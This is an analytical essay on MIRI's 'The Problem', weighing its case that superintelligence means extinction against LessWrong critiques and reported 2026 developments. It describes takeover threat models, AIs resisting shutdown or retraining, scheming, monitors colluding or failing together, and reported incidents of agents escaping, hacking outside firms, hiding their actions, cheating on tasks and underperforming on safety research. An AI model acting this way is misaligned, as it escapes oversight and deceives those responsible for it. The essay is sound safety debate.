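# MIRI's essay "The Problem": its case that superintelligence means extinction, and its call for a halt

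## What is "The Problem", and how was it received?

"The Problem" is an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's, and that governments should therefore halt its development worldwide. ASI means an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Nobody has built one, but the leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human can. MIRI's staff wrote that they could not comfortably rule out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that they would be moderately surprised if none existed in two decades.

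Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, intending to build a superintelligence himself. According to *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, he soon came to worry more about the dangers and changed the institute's focus accordingly. Its staff then spent some two decades on the technical side of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to reliably pursue the objectives its developers intend. Lately they have turned to public outreach. In *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now MIRI's president, said that "awareness raising" occupied him much more than research. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a representative warned donors to expect projects unlike anything MIRI had tried before.

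MIRI published "The Problem" on its website in February 2025, along with a shorter summary called the "Briefing". It reposted the essay on 5 August 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue. According to a footnote in the LessWrong version (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues' *The Problem*, 2025), Rob Bensinger was the main writer and Mitchell Howe made major contributions throughout. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed the text, and Gretta Duleba oversaw the project.

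The LessWrong version of the essay opens with a note that the team wrote it independently of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, and did not intend it as a preview. Readers commonly take it for a digest of the book because Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed the essay, the conclusion is the same, and the essay's last part contains the sentence "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." The book's thesis, reproduced on LessWrong's reference page *IABIED* (2025), is that everyone on Earth "will die" if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, whereas the essay calls extinction "the expected outcome". An objection to the book's certainty may therefore not apply to the essay, though the difference is small, given the number that MIRI goes on to attach.

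### The five claims

MIRI arranges the essay under five numbered claims. In brief:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and systems with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will very likely be goal-oriented, in the sense that it will keep steering the world toward some particular outcome whatever gets in its way.
3. The goals it pursues will very likely not be the ones its developers intended.
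4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal to humanity, whether it killed people deliberately or as a side effect of its other operations.
5. Governments can still avert the catastrophe if their response is aggressive enough.

MIRI's argument depends heavily on the claim that superintelligent AI would be goal-oriented. MIRI expects this because it considers solving problems over a long time horizon "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. It argues that a system that finishes long tasks in an unpredictable world must be able to plan around obstacles and be disposed to keep doing so. The usual example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no desires or feelings in the human sense but adapts its play to every obstacle an opponent puts up. If MIRI is wrong about this, and an AI could do years of scientific work without persistently pursuing any outcome in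 the world, it would matter much less whether developers could give it the right goals, and it would have no evident motive for harming anyone.

If MIRI is right, then AIs with very different goals would also share sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. An AI could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because it is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is still running. In the argument for lethality, instrumental convergence provides the motive and the lack of a ceiling on AI ability provides the means. The argument requires both, because owners can delete a weak AI that has bad goals, and AI companies say they are trying to make a very powerful AI that has good ones.

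To argue that the AI's goals will be wrong, MIRI divides alignment into two problems, following earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the task of choosing a training objective that captures what the developers want. If it fails, an AI that pursues the objective will produce something they didn't want. Inner alignment is the task of getting the trained AI to adopt the intended goal rather than some by-product of training. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental difficulty, because the choice of goal matters only once developers can get an AI to adopt it.

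MIRI also raises the problem of the first critical try. At some point a safety method must work on an AI that is able to take over, and a failure at that point cannot be corrected, even if engineers have corrected many failures on weaker systems. The argument about goals therefore also depends on the argument about ability. How much it does depends on the speed of takeoff, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. MIRI and its closest colleagues disagree most about whether a slow takeoff would make the first critical try much easier.

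The policy claim depends on all of this and more. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down frontier AI projects or enact a general ban. It then wants an enforced worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until it can be built safely. A reader might grant that misaligned superintelligence would be lethal and still reject the halt because they doubt governments could enforce it or believe researchers will solve alignment in time. MIRI flatly denies that researchers will do so, and does not expect even a well-funded crash programme to identify the solutions that work. A reader who doubts several of the claims could still want an off switch, which MIRI also recommends for dealing with lesser mishaps.

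### What "upward of 90%" refers to

"The Problem" concludes that "human extinction is the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt AI development. MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response.

The condition is easy to drop and changes the meaning. The figure is not the chance that a superintelligence, once built, kills everyone. It describes a world in which governments do little, and in that world somebody must first build the thing. Leaving aside other routes to extinction:

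P(extinction | no policy response) = P(ASI is built | no policy response) × P(extinction | ASI is built, no policy response)

For the product of the two factors to exceed 0.9, each must exceed 0.9. The second factor can be split into three steps that MIRI argues for: the system has goals, the goals are wrong, and wrong goals are lethal. That makes four factors, each conditional on those before it. If they were equal, each would have to be about 97% (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90). MIRI doesn't assign probabilities to these steps or give a date by which extinction would come.

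MIRI is also confident because it holds that most goals an ASI might have, and most outcomes it might bring about, would be incompatible with human life. On this view, not knowing the details doesn't justify assuming even odds, just as having two possible outcomes doesn't give a lottery player a 50% chance of winning. In the comments under *The Problem*, someone who had worked on the essay defended its talk of "default outcomes" similarly. This commenter argued that the path from present AI to superintelligence is too uncertain to model with much confidence, and that the various hopeful scenarios would tend to fail together, so their small chances shouldn't be added up into a large one. That warning is fair, but it is less clear why deep uncertainty about the path should support a figure above 90% rather than one nearer the middle.

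None of the experts MIRI quotes puts the risk of extinction at "upward of 90%". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, once suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion put the existential threat at more than 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence until he resigned, gave a range from 10% to 90%. The one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which MIRI quotes near the start and which many senior researchers signed, calls reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but gives no number. These sources support the view that the danger is serious, but the higher figure rests on MIRI's own argument alone.

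In October 2026, Soares told a podcast host that he saw a better than even chance that humanity does not have a decade left, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). This later estimate is not a downward revision of the essay's 90%, because it covers only the next decade and allows for the possibility that governments will act.

### How readers received the essay

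LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, meaning they selected it for the forum's whole readership, and it drew more than 200 comments. Those who praised it valued it as a concise introduction. Eight days after it appeared there, another user posted a critique titled *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*.

The most persistent critics in the comments also thought AI was dangerous. One put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35% and said this was not so far from MIRI's position. Another gave roughly even odds that early alignment work would go well enough for people to hand the rest over to AIs. They objected that the essay argued for near-certain extinction without addressing the considerations that more hopeful researchers rely on, above all the possibility of some years with AIs of about human ability before superintelligence arrives. One of them wrote that the criticism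 would have been milder if MIRI had argued only that AI poses very large risks and that survival looks uncertain.

A contributor from MIRI's side answered that the essay is a brief explainer for newcomers, that takeoff speed is not among the first objections such readers raise, and that addressing every variant of a fringe view could leave the public thinking that experts somewhere have the problem under control. Fuller replies to objections were to go into a separate resource, which by then was about 200,000 words long. This is a reasonable defence of the essay as public writing, but a weaker defence of the 90% figure. A reader who is asked to accept 90% has some claim to hear why informed people who share most of the premises estimate only 35%, and even a 35% chance of takeover would be an argument for drastic policy.

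### The book, and its authors' view a year later

The book reached far more people. MIRI (2025) reported that it placed seventh on the *New York Times* combined bestseller list and eighth in hardcover nonfiction in September 2025, and in October the *New Yorker* added it to its list of the year's best books so far. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) name the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as admirers of the book. They also report that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026.

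Some reviewers were hostile. Asterisk complained that some examples do not quite make sense and that the authors never fully explain some of their premises. Its most serious criticism was that the authors are "persistently unable to update their priors". That criticism concerns opinions they have held for two decades, and it applies to the essay only to the extent that its reasoning dates from the same period. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sensibly held that only the truth of such a thesis matters. The dispute was still continuing in September 2026, when the news site Zeteo commissioned two opposing essays. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, wrote for the alarmed side, and the technology critic Paris Marx wrote for the sceptics.

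*One Year Closer* appeared on 16 September 2026, the book's first anniversary. It first reviews the year since publication, which Yudkowsky and colleagues plainly think bears them out, and then judges how the book has aged. AI agents learned to do software tasks that take a programmer hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with what the piece calls nation-state-level hacking ability. From May onward, agents inside OpenAI broke loose and got onto the internet, and in July they began hacking other companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and fault OpenAI for disclosing the affair late and incompletely.

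These events bear most directly on the essay's claim about goal-orientation. In early 2025 MIRI had predicted that AI systems would look more goal-oriented as they got better at long tasks, and agents that hack outside companies while doing their work fit that prediction well. The events also show that developers did not get the behaviour they intended. They are much weaker evidence that superintelligence would be lethal, since the agents were well short of superintelligence and people stopped them.

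In the book, a fictional AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines, and only eventually releases a virus. On the podcast that Gioino covered, Soares revised this picture, saying that a real escaped AI would probably move faster. In the July attack, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Soares found some encouragement in this attack, because it had made parts of his argument visible to the public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

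## How quickly would AI pass human ability, and would a slower rise make it safer?

The rest of MIRI's case assumes that AI will become much more capable than people. If progress levelled off near the ability of good human scientists, a misaligned AI might do great harm, but people could probably contain it and learn from the mistake. MIRI gives several reasons to expect progress to continue past that level.

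Modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, though they use far more energy, and a computer can have a much larger working memory than a brain. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many processors, and they can run many copies of a finished system at once. Evolution could not scale up the human brain so easily, because a larger head would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. Engineers can also redesign a digital system after releasing it, and an AI that is good at AI research could do this itself. Each improvement might help it find the next one, a loop that the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". People are also poor at some basic operations of science, such as mental arithmetic, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best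 human scientists marked the limit of what is possible.

These are good reasons to think there is a lot of room above the human level, and the critics discussed below accept that. But these reasons don't show how long AI would take to get through the human range. MIRI relies mainly on precedent for that. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without access to human games, passed every human player in three days. But few problems in science or war are like Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result.

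### A nation of fast scientists

MIRI illustrates what a superintelligence could do by asking readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. Each of them would do about 192 years of thinking in a week, which MIRI rounds up to two hundred years of scientific progress. It calls this a minimum, because an AI might also have better thoughts than people and better ways of sharing them. It infers that such an AI would defeat humanity for the same reason a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

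MIRI goes on to concede that faster thinking doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. New technology usually requires physical tests, and a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make a shopping trip 100 times shorter, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. Suppose a project takes ten years, five of them spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. If the thinking went 10,000 times faster, it would take less than five hours, but the experiments would still take five years, so the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

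The AI could therefore achieve anything like two centuries of progress a week only if it needed far fewer experiments. MIRI argues that it would. Google's programmers can try several designs a day, whereas the designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations, because every real test is slow and expensive. To a mind that thinks fast enough, every test is slow, so the AI would also plan carefully and rely on simulations. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, since experiments on small things run faster.

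This is plausible where good simulations exist but doubtful elsewhere. However, MIRI's conclusion doesn't depend on the full two centuries. A lead of a few decades in weapons might well be enough, especially for an adversary that hides its abilities until it is ready to strike, as MIRI expects a superintelligence to do.

### "As soon as AI can do X"

In its most criticised sentence, "The Problem" claims that AI far surpasses every human at a task "as soon as" it can do the task at all, or "very soon afterwards". In the comments on MIRI's LessWrong post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AIs that may be misaligned, asked for a citation. He thought the claim was false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, writing essays, writing code, recognising a dog in a picture and buying things online. He wrote that it mostly fits Go if being able to play "at all" means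 beating one of the thousand best professionals, but he called that definition cherry-picked.

Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic and gave figures that support Greenblatt. Go programs could play, though not very well, in 2009 and took about eight years to far surpass every human. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s and took about forty years to do the same. Image recognition took about five years, from 2012 to 2017. The same person defended a milder claim, that once AI competes with professionals at a task, people can usually keep up for no more than a few years. The original sentence was still on MIRI's website in July 2026.

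The milder claim has much better support, and it is enough to show that AI is likely to pass human ability. But "a handful of years" is very different from "very soon afterwards", and MIRI and its closest colleagues disagree largely about that difference.

### What people could do with a few years

Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, replied that the milder wording "substantially complicates the argument for AI takeover". If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security exist for several years before any that are wildly superhuman, he argued, superintelligence would arrive in a world quite unlike today's. The danger would be more obvious, and people could put the human-level AIs to work on alignment, study when AIs become misaligned, try out remedies, and use the weaker systems to guard against stronger ones.

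Shlegeris, the commenter who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, thought a three-year window would make a takeover roughly a third as likely. Taken at face value, this factor accounts for the whole gap between his estimate and MIRI's "upward of 90%", though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Another estimate in the comments on MIRI's post was a median of about 18 months between human-level systems and ones that would be much harder to stop.

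AIs could do a lot of work even in a short window. Greenblatt imagined a company with AIs that outperform top human experts at research and try hard to do what the company wants. He guessed that they might supply three million years of labour per year, with each copy working at 50 times human speed, which amounts to 60,000 copies. If the company gave a fifth of this labour to alignment for two months, 12,000 copies would each do about eight years of work. Greenblatt thought this would make the situation "probably" fine, unless takeoff is very fast or alignment is very hard. His factor of 50, at which a week contains about a year of thought, is far below MIRI's 10,000.

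A contributor to the essay objected that Greenblatt had started by assuming aligned AIs, which is the point in dispute. This is partly right. Greenblatt himself gave about a 40% chance that such systems would scheme by default, that is, pretend to share their developers' aims while working against them. But his argument does narrow the problem to aligning AIs of roughly human ability well enough that people can trust their research. The contributor also saw no reason why AIs should be more useful for safety than for building stronger AIs, and expected the gap between the two to widen as AI improves. This second objection seems to me harder to answer, because it would apply even if the AIs were perfectly honest.

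### The first critical try

Asterisk's review of the book made a complaint similar to Shlegeris's. The book says humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. The reviewer argued that this follows only if AI leaps from subhuman to superhuman, which the book hardly tries to show, and that continuous progress would give people more than one chance. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and he explained why in the comments on MIRI's post.

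He compared AI development to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn a lot from the dragon while it is small and harmless, but once it can defeat the army and burn the city, everything they learned has to carry over correctly the first time. It doesn't help if the dragon takes a decade to mature instead of a day, or if a hundred dragons grow at different rates, because at some point the keepers still go from learning from their mistakes to being killed by one.

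Another commenter explained why this is worse for AI than for most machines. Crash tests are good evidence about cars because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the ones tested. But a superintelligence could recognise whether it had a real opportunity to take over, so testing it would be like testing a satellite that runs one set of code on the ground and substantially different code after launch.

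Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk, but denied that lessons from weaker AIs would probably fail to carry over to stronger ones. By analogy, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Shlegeris distinguished the ability at which AIs start to plot against people from the ability at which they could win. If plotting starts well before AIs could win, researchers can catch weak AIs at it and test remedies. If it starts well after, people will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help. The worst case is that AIs reach both thresholds together, but Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect that, since individual humans are clever enough to plot but cannot overpower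 humanity.

Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical in which 24 things change between the safe situation and the deadly one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve changes, and they foresee and test for another six. That leaves six that nobody saw coming. If one-third of the researchers' solutions fail under those six changes, everyone dies. Shlegeris doubted that so much would change at once, since machine learning doesn't normally have many large discontinuities. Yudkowsky's examples of changes included AIs becoming smarter than any individual, then smarter than humanity, and gaining access to things they never had in training. The hypothetical illustrates his view, but he offered no evidence for the numbers.

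A further commenter asked why losing a third of the solutions should be fatal. If a company watches its AI with several monitors and shuts it down when any one of them detects a dangerous plan, the AI has to get past them all. Suppose there are six safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of holding, and they fail independently:

P(all six hold) = (2/3)⁶ = 64/729 ≈ 9%

P(at least one holds) = 1 − (1/3)⁶ = 728/729 ≈ 99.9%

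The 9% applies if each safeguard solves a different problem and any unsolved problem is fatal, which is Yudkowsky's view. The 99.9% applies if any safeguard can prevent a takeover by itself.

However, the higher figure depends on the safeguards failing independently. Monitors that a company trains on similar data will tend to have similar blind spots, and an AI that can recognize one test can probably recognize others like it. If all six safeguards always failed together, the chance that at least one would hold would be only two-thirds. Even a 10% chance of some shared failure, such as the monitors colluding with the AI, would limit that chance to 90% at most, however many monitors the company added. Redundancy works in aircraft partly because nothing on board is trying to make all the engines fail at once, whereas an AI might try to defeat all its safeguards together.

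### What happened in 2026

In August 2025 Greenblatt listed mathematics among the skills at which AI was not vastly better than people. Fifteen months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026).

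AI may have succeeded in mathematics largely because a computer can check a proof, whereas no such test exists for judging which research finding matters. Its record in AI research is more mixed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. This unevenness fits MIRI's prediction that weak AIs would show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", but it fits the "as soon as" sentence badly, because AI has been helping with AI research for a while and still cannot do the most important parts alone.

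Whether progress is speeding up matters more for the takeoff dispute. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided more direct evidence in November. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

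The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. People are still running the loop that Good described as long as AI needs them for the most important parts of the work.

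Even so, Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so with computing power unchanged, labour must rise four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. On these assumptions, progress speeds up much less than labour increases, which is the same kind of bottleneck that MIRI concedes for its nation of scientists.

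Cotra warned that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, taking the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A doubling without a shortage of computing power refutes the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

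Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed how much of that acceleration was due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and allowing for this brings AI's share below half. He used a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take about 5.3 times as much labour if computing power stayed the same, but about 3 times as much if computing power for experiments doubled.

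Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) raises the more basic objection that automating AI research might not quickly produce an AI that excels at everything else, because other fields may need data that are slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings cannot show whether this is true. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is also unsure how far its benchmark results carry over to broader ability in the real world.

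Many forecasters nevertheless changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 AI will reach the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he now expects it by 2030. Greenblatt, who had argued against assuming a very fast takeoff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Christiano, whom Shlegeris had cited against Yudkowsky, now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (2026). Mowshowitz himself thought people had revised their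 forecasts too far, and advised readers to be prepared for things to look mostly normal when 2029 arrives.

The critics on LessWrong were right that AIs with many human-level abilities would exist before superintelligence, and that people could learn from them. But the acceleration leaves less time for that. Progress that would have taken three years at the old pace takes 18 months at double the pace, and less if the pace keeps rising. The lost time matters less if alignment research speeds up equally, as it might in Greenblatt's scenario. That would require companies to devote enough of their AI labour to it, and the AIs to do the work as well as they can. In the week after METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

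## Would a superintelligence pursue goals that lead to human extinction?

An AI more capable than people would endanger them only if it used its abilities against them. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would do so because it would persistently pursue some goal, the goal would not be the one its developers wanted, and pursuing it would kill everyone.

### Does solving long problems require goals?

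MIRI expects any AI that can finish large engineering projects to be as persistent as the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy. If the AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in its path is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall.

A developer who wants to retrain the AI is also an obstacle. Suppose the AI pursues goal 1 and the developer wants it to pursue goal 2. A future in which the AI pursues goal 2 is usually bad by the standard of goal 1, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. Developers therefore couldn't count on correcting a powerful AI's goals later.

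*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) gives Yudkowsky's explanation of why training produces this tenacity. OpenAI trained its model o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors, backtrack and try other routes. In one security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret, but a fault had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found another fault that gave it access to the machine running the test, started the program itself and had it print the secret. Yudkowsky argues that no equally simple version of o1 would solve hard problems but give up here, just as no equally simple version of the chess engine Stockfish would win as reliably while casually letting its opponent take a pawn or two.

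The critique *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* argues that the step from goal-orientation to danger rests on a fallacy. In its example, someone wondering how many children a stranger has reasons that the answer is a non-negative 32-bit integer, a whole number that fits a standard computer format. Almost all such integers are greater than a million, so the person concludes that the stranger probably has more than a million children. The mistake is to replace a specific premise (this is a count of children) with a vaguer one (this is a 32-bit integer) and then forget the specific one.

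The critic applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums by itself. It will be goal-directed, since it must deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and prioritize finishing the stadium over putting a splendid statue outside. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, goal-directed agents often seek to eliminate threats. But building a stadium doesn't require eliminating anyone. To conclude that this AI would eliminate people, one has to ignore its specific task and reason about goal-directed agents in general.

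One commenter replied that the critic had skipped MIRI's argument about wrong goals. If developers accidentally produced an AI that builds stadiums regardless of the law, the commenter said, it might threaten the mayor to get a permit. The commenter added that many valuable tasks, unlike building a stadium, have no completion date. An AI that runs a stadium for maximum income can always earn more, for instance by making its tickets the standard currency. The critic answered that both arguments assume the AI wants something, which nobody had yet shown to follow from the premise that it successfully builds stadiums.

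Another comment set out when the alleged fallacy would matter. Let Y mean that a system is goal-directed, X that it carries out complex long tasks, and A that it seeks to eliminate threats. If every system that does long tasks is goal-directed, then:

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X)

Suppose that only 5% of goal-directed systems would leave threats alone, but half of those that do long tasks would. Among 1,000 goal-directed systems, 50 would then leave threats alone, so at most 100 could be systems that do long tasks, since half of those 100 would account for all 50. MIRI's reasoning would thus mislead only if AIs that do long tasks were a small minority of goal-directed systems, but the commenter considered them the standard example. If they made up half of the 1,000, at least 450 of those 500, or 90%, would seek to eliminate threats.

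The critic replied that the condition is easy to meet. Instrumental convergence concerns a vaguely defined class of possible agents, and the AIs that companies build for useful work could be a tiny and unusual part of it. This seems right, so MIRI has to show empirically that training an AI for long tasks makes it pursue outcomes more broadly than the tasks require.

The critic doubted that it does. The critic suggested that a company could assemble a stadium-building AI from many AIs that had each done well on smaller jobs, or train one in a detailed simulation and watch how it behaved. Coding models sometimes cheat on tests they can't pass, but the critic had never seen one talk a user into an easier specification, as a model might if it wanted above all to pass. A commenter objected that companies could use these methods only for work people already understand. For harder tasks, the commenter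 said, an AI might have to create more AIs along the way, and nobody would understand the result.

*Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the newsletter Changing Lanes, also complained that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later acknowledged some contrary evidence from Anthropic. Models grading transcripts gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when they learned that a positive grade would. The models apparently favoured an outcome outside their assigned task. But the preference was merciful, and the experiment doesn't show that a model would pursue it for years against resistance.

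### Would the goals be the wrong ones?

Engineers design a learning algorithm, and the algorithm produces the network. Geoffrey Hinton compares designing the algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, and MIRI infers that developers can neither choose an AI's goals precisely nor determine them by inspecting the finished network. Training scores behaviour, so an AI that has the intended goal gets the same score as one that behaves identically for another reason. Similarly, a tiger trained with a whip not to eat its trainer hasn't come to share the trainer's desire to live, and a slightly cleverer tiger would see that the whipping would stop if the trainer died.

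Outer alignment, choosing the right objective, is difficult because human values are complicated and a powerful AI may satisfy an objective in ways its designers never imagined. But MIRI considers this secondary to inner alignment, getting the AI to adopt a chosen goal at all.

MIRI cites evolution as evidence that inner alignment will fail. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on an organism's genes, but people came to want things that only correlated with this, such as sweet and fatty food. A taste for such food was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but holds that both find simple solutions that barely work and then build on them.

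The philosopher Will MacAskill criticised the book's version of this analogy, and most of his objection applies to the essay too. He argues that AI developers train for good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, whereas evolution did not select for creatures that would maximise their genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments. Developers can also observe an AI in a wide range of settings, including ones chosen to provoke failures, and shape it more finely than selection among random genomes allows. They have some ability to look inside it, and they can train against a desire for power, which evolution favoured.

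A defender of the book answered that Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy only to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. According to the defender, they are pessimistic because they also think some complications are hard to spot or repair, and some appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built other AIs. Shlegeris doubted that many readers would find so precise an argument in the book. Rob Bensinger, the essay's main writer, argued that the point can be made without evolution. In his account, training for success produces many partly conflicting drives that happen to balance during training, and developers patch the symptoms without finding the causes. For example, a model might behave well until its users switch to Portuguese.

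Other critics prefer the analogy of animal breeding, because breeders, like developers, select on purpose. The reply was that no breeder's animals go through a change comparable to an AI going from helpful assistant to something that could take over. On this view, researchers can't test in advance how an AI would behave after that change, just as they couldn't learn how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy by asking them to pretend.

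MacAskill's list weakens the inference from evolution, because evolution has no foresight and so is poor evidence about what developers with some foresight will produce. The list shows that developers have better tools than evolution had, but those tools may still not be good enough. MacAskill puts existential risk from AI between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts.

Another commenter noticed that MIRI's reasoning assumes all goals are about equally hard to instil, and someone who does some work for MIRI confirmed that it does. The commenter's counterexample was that developers would have little trouble getting a superintelligence to amass power, because almost any goal gives it a reason to do so. This exception doesn't help unless some goal that people want is also unusually easy to instil.

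Peter McCluskey's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) proposes giving an AI the goal of corrigibility, a disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky has called corrigibility unnatural for an AI that reasons about consequences, and compared instilling it to training a system on arithmetic and then expecting it to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. McCluskey replies that corrigibility looks unnatural only when developers add it to other goals that conflict with it. In CAST, a proposal by Max Harms of MIRI, corrigibility is the AI's only ultimate goal, so retraining would no longer threaten what the AI is trying to achieve.

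McCluskey also expects corrigibility to have a "basin of attraction": a nearly corrigible AI should help its developers find and repair its remaining defects, so they needn't make it perfectly corrigible at the start. He is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas needed for alignment, and he thinks training AIs will soon be more like training dogs than training tigers. He also mentions another option, Eric Drexler's proposal to keep AIs tool-like, with very short-term goals.

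This is a good answer to the claim that every goal makes an AI resist correction, but it doesn't solve inner alignment. Developers would still have to get the AI into the basin, and an AI that acts corrigible only while people are watching would be outside it. McCluskey concedes that the companies' current practices give little reason to be confident that they will choose the right methods.

### Why would the wrong goals be lethal?

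MIRI describes three ways in which a superintelligence that doesn't care about people could kill them. It could use their air, water, food and bodies as matter or energy for something else. It could remove them as competitors, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Or it could kill them as a side effect, since machines that copy themselves exponentially might give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. It wouldn't need to hate people to do any of this, just as a builder doesn't need to hate the crabgrass on a construction site to clear it.

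Some optimists answer with David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which states that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky works through an example with two countries:

| | 10 hotdogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, without trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |

If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, each still ends up with 30 buns and 30 hotdogs. Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both have gained even though Freedonia was better at making both goods.

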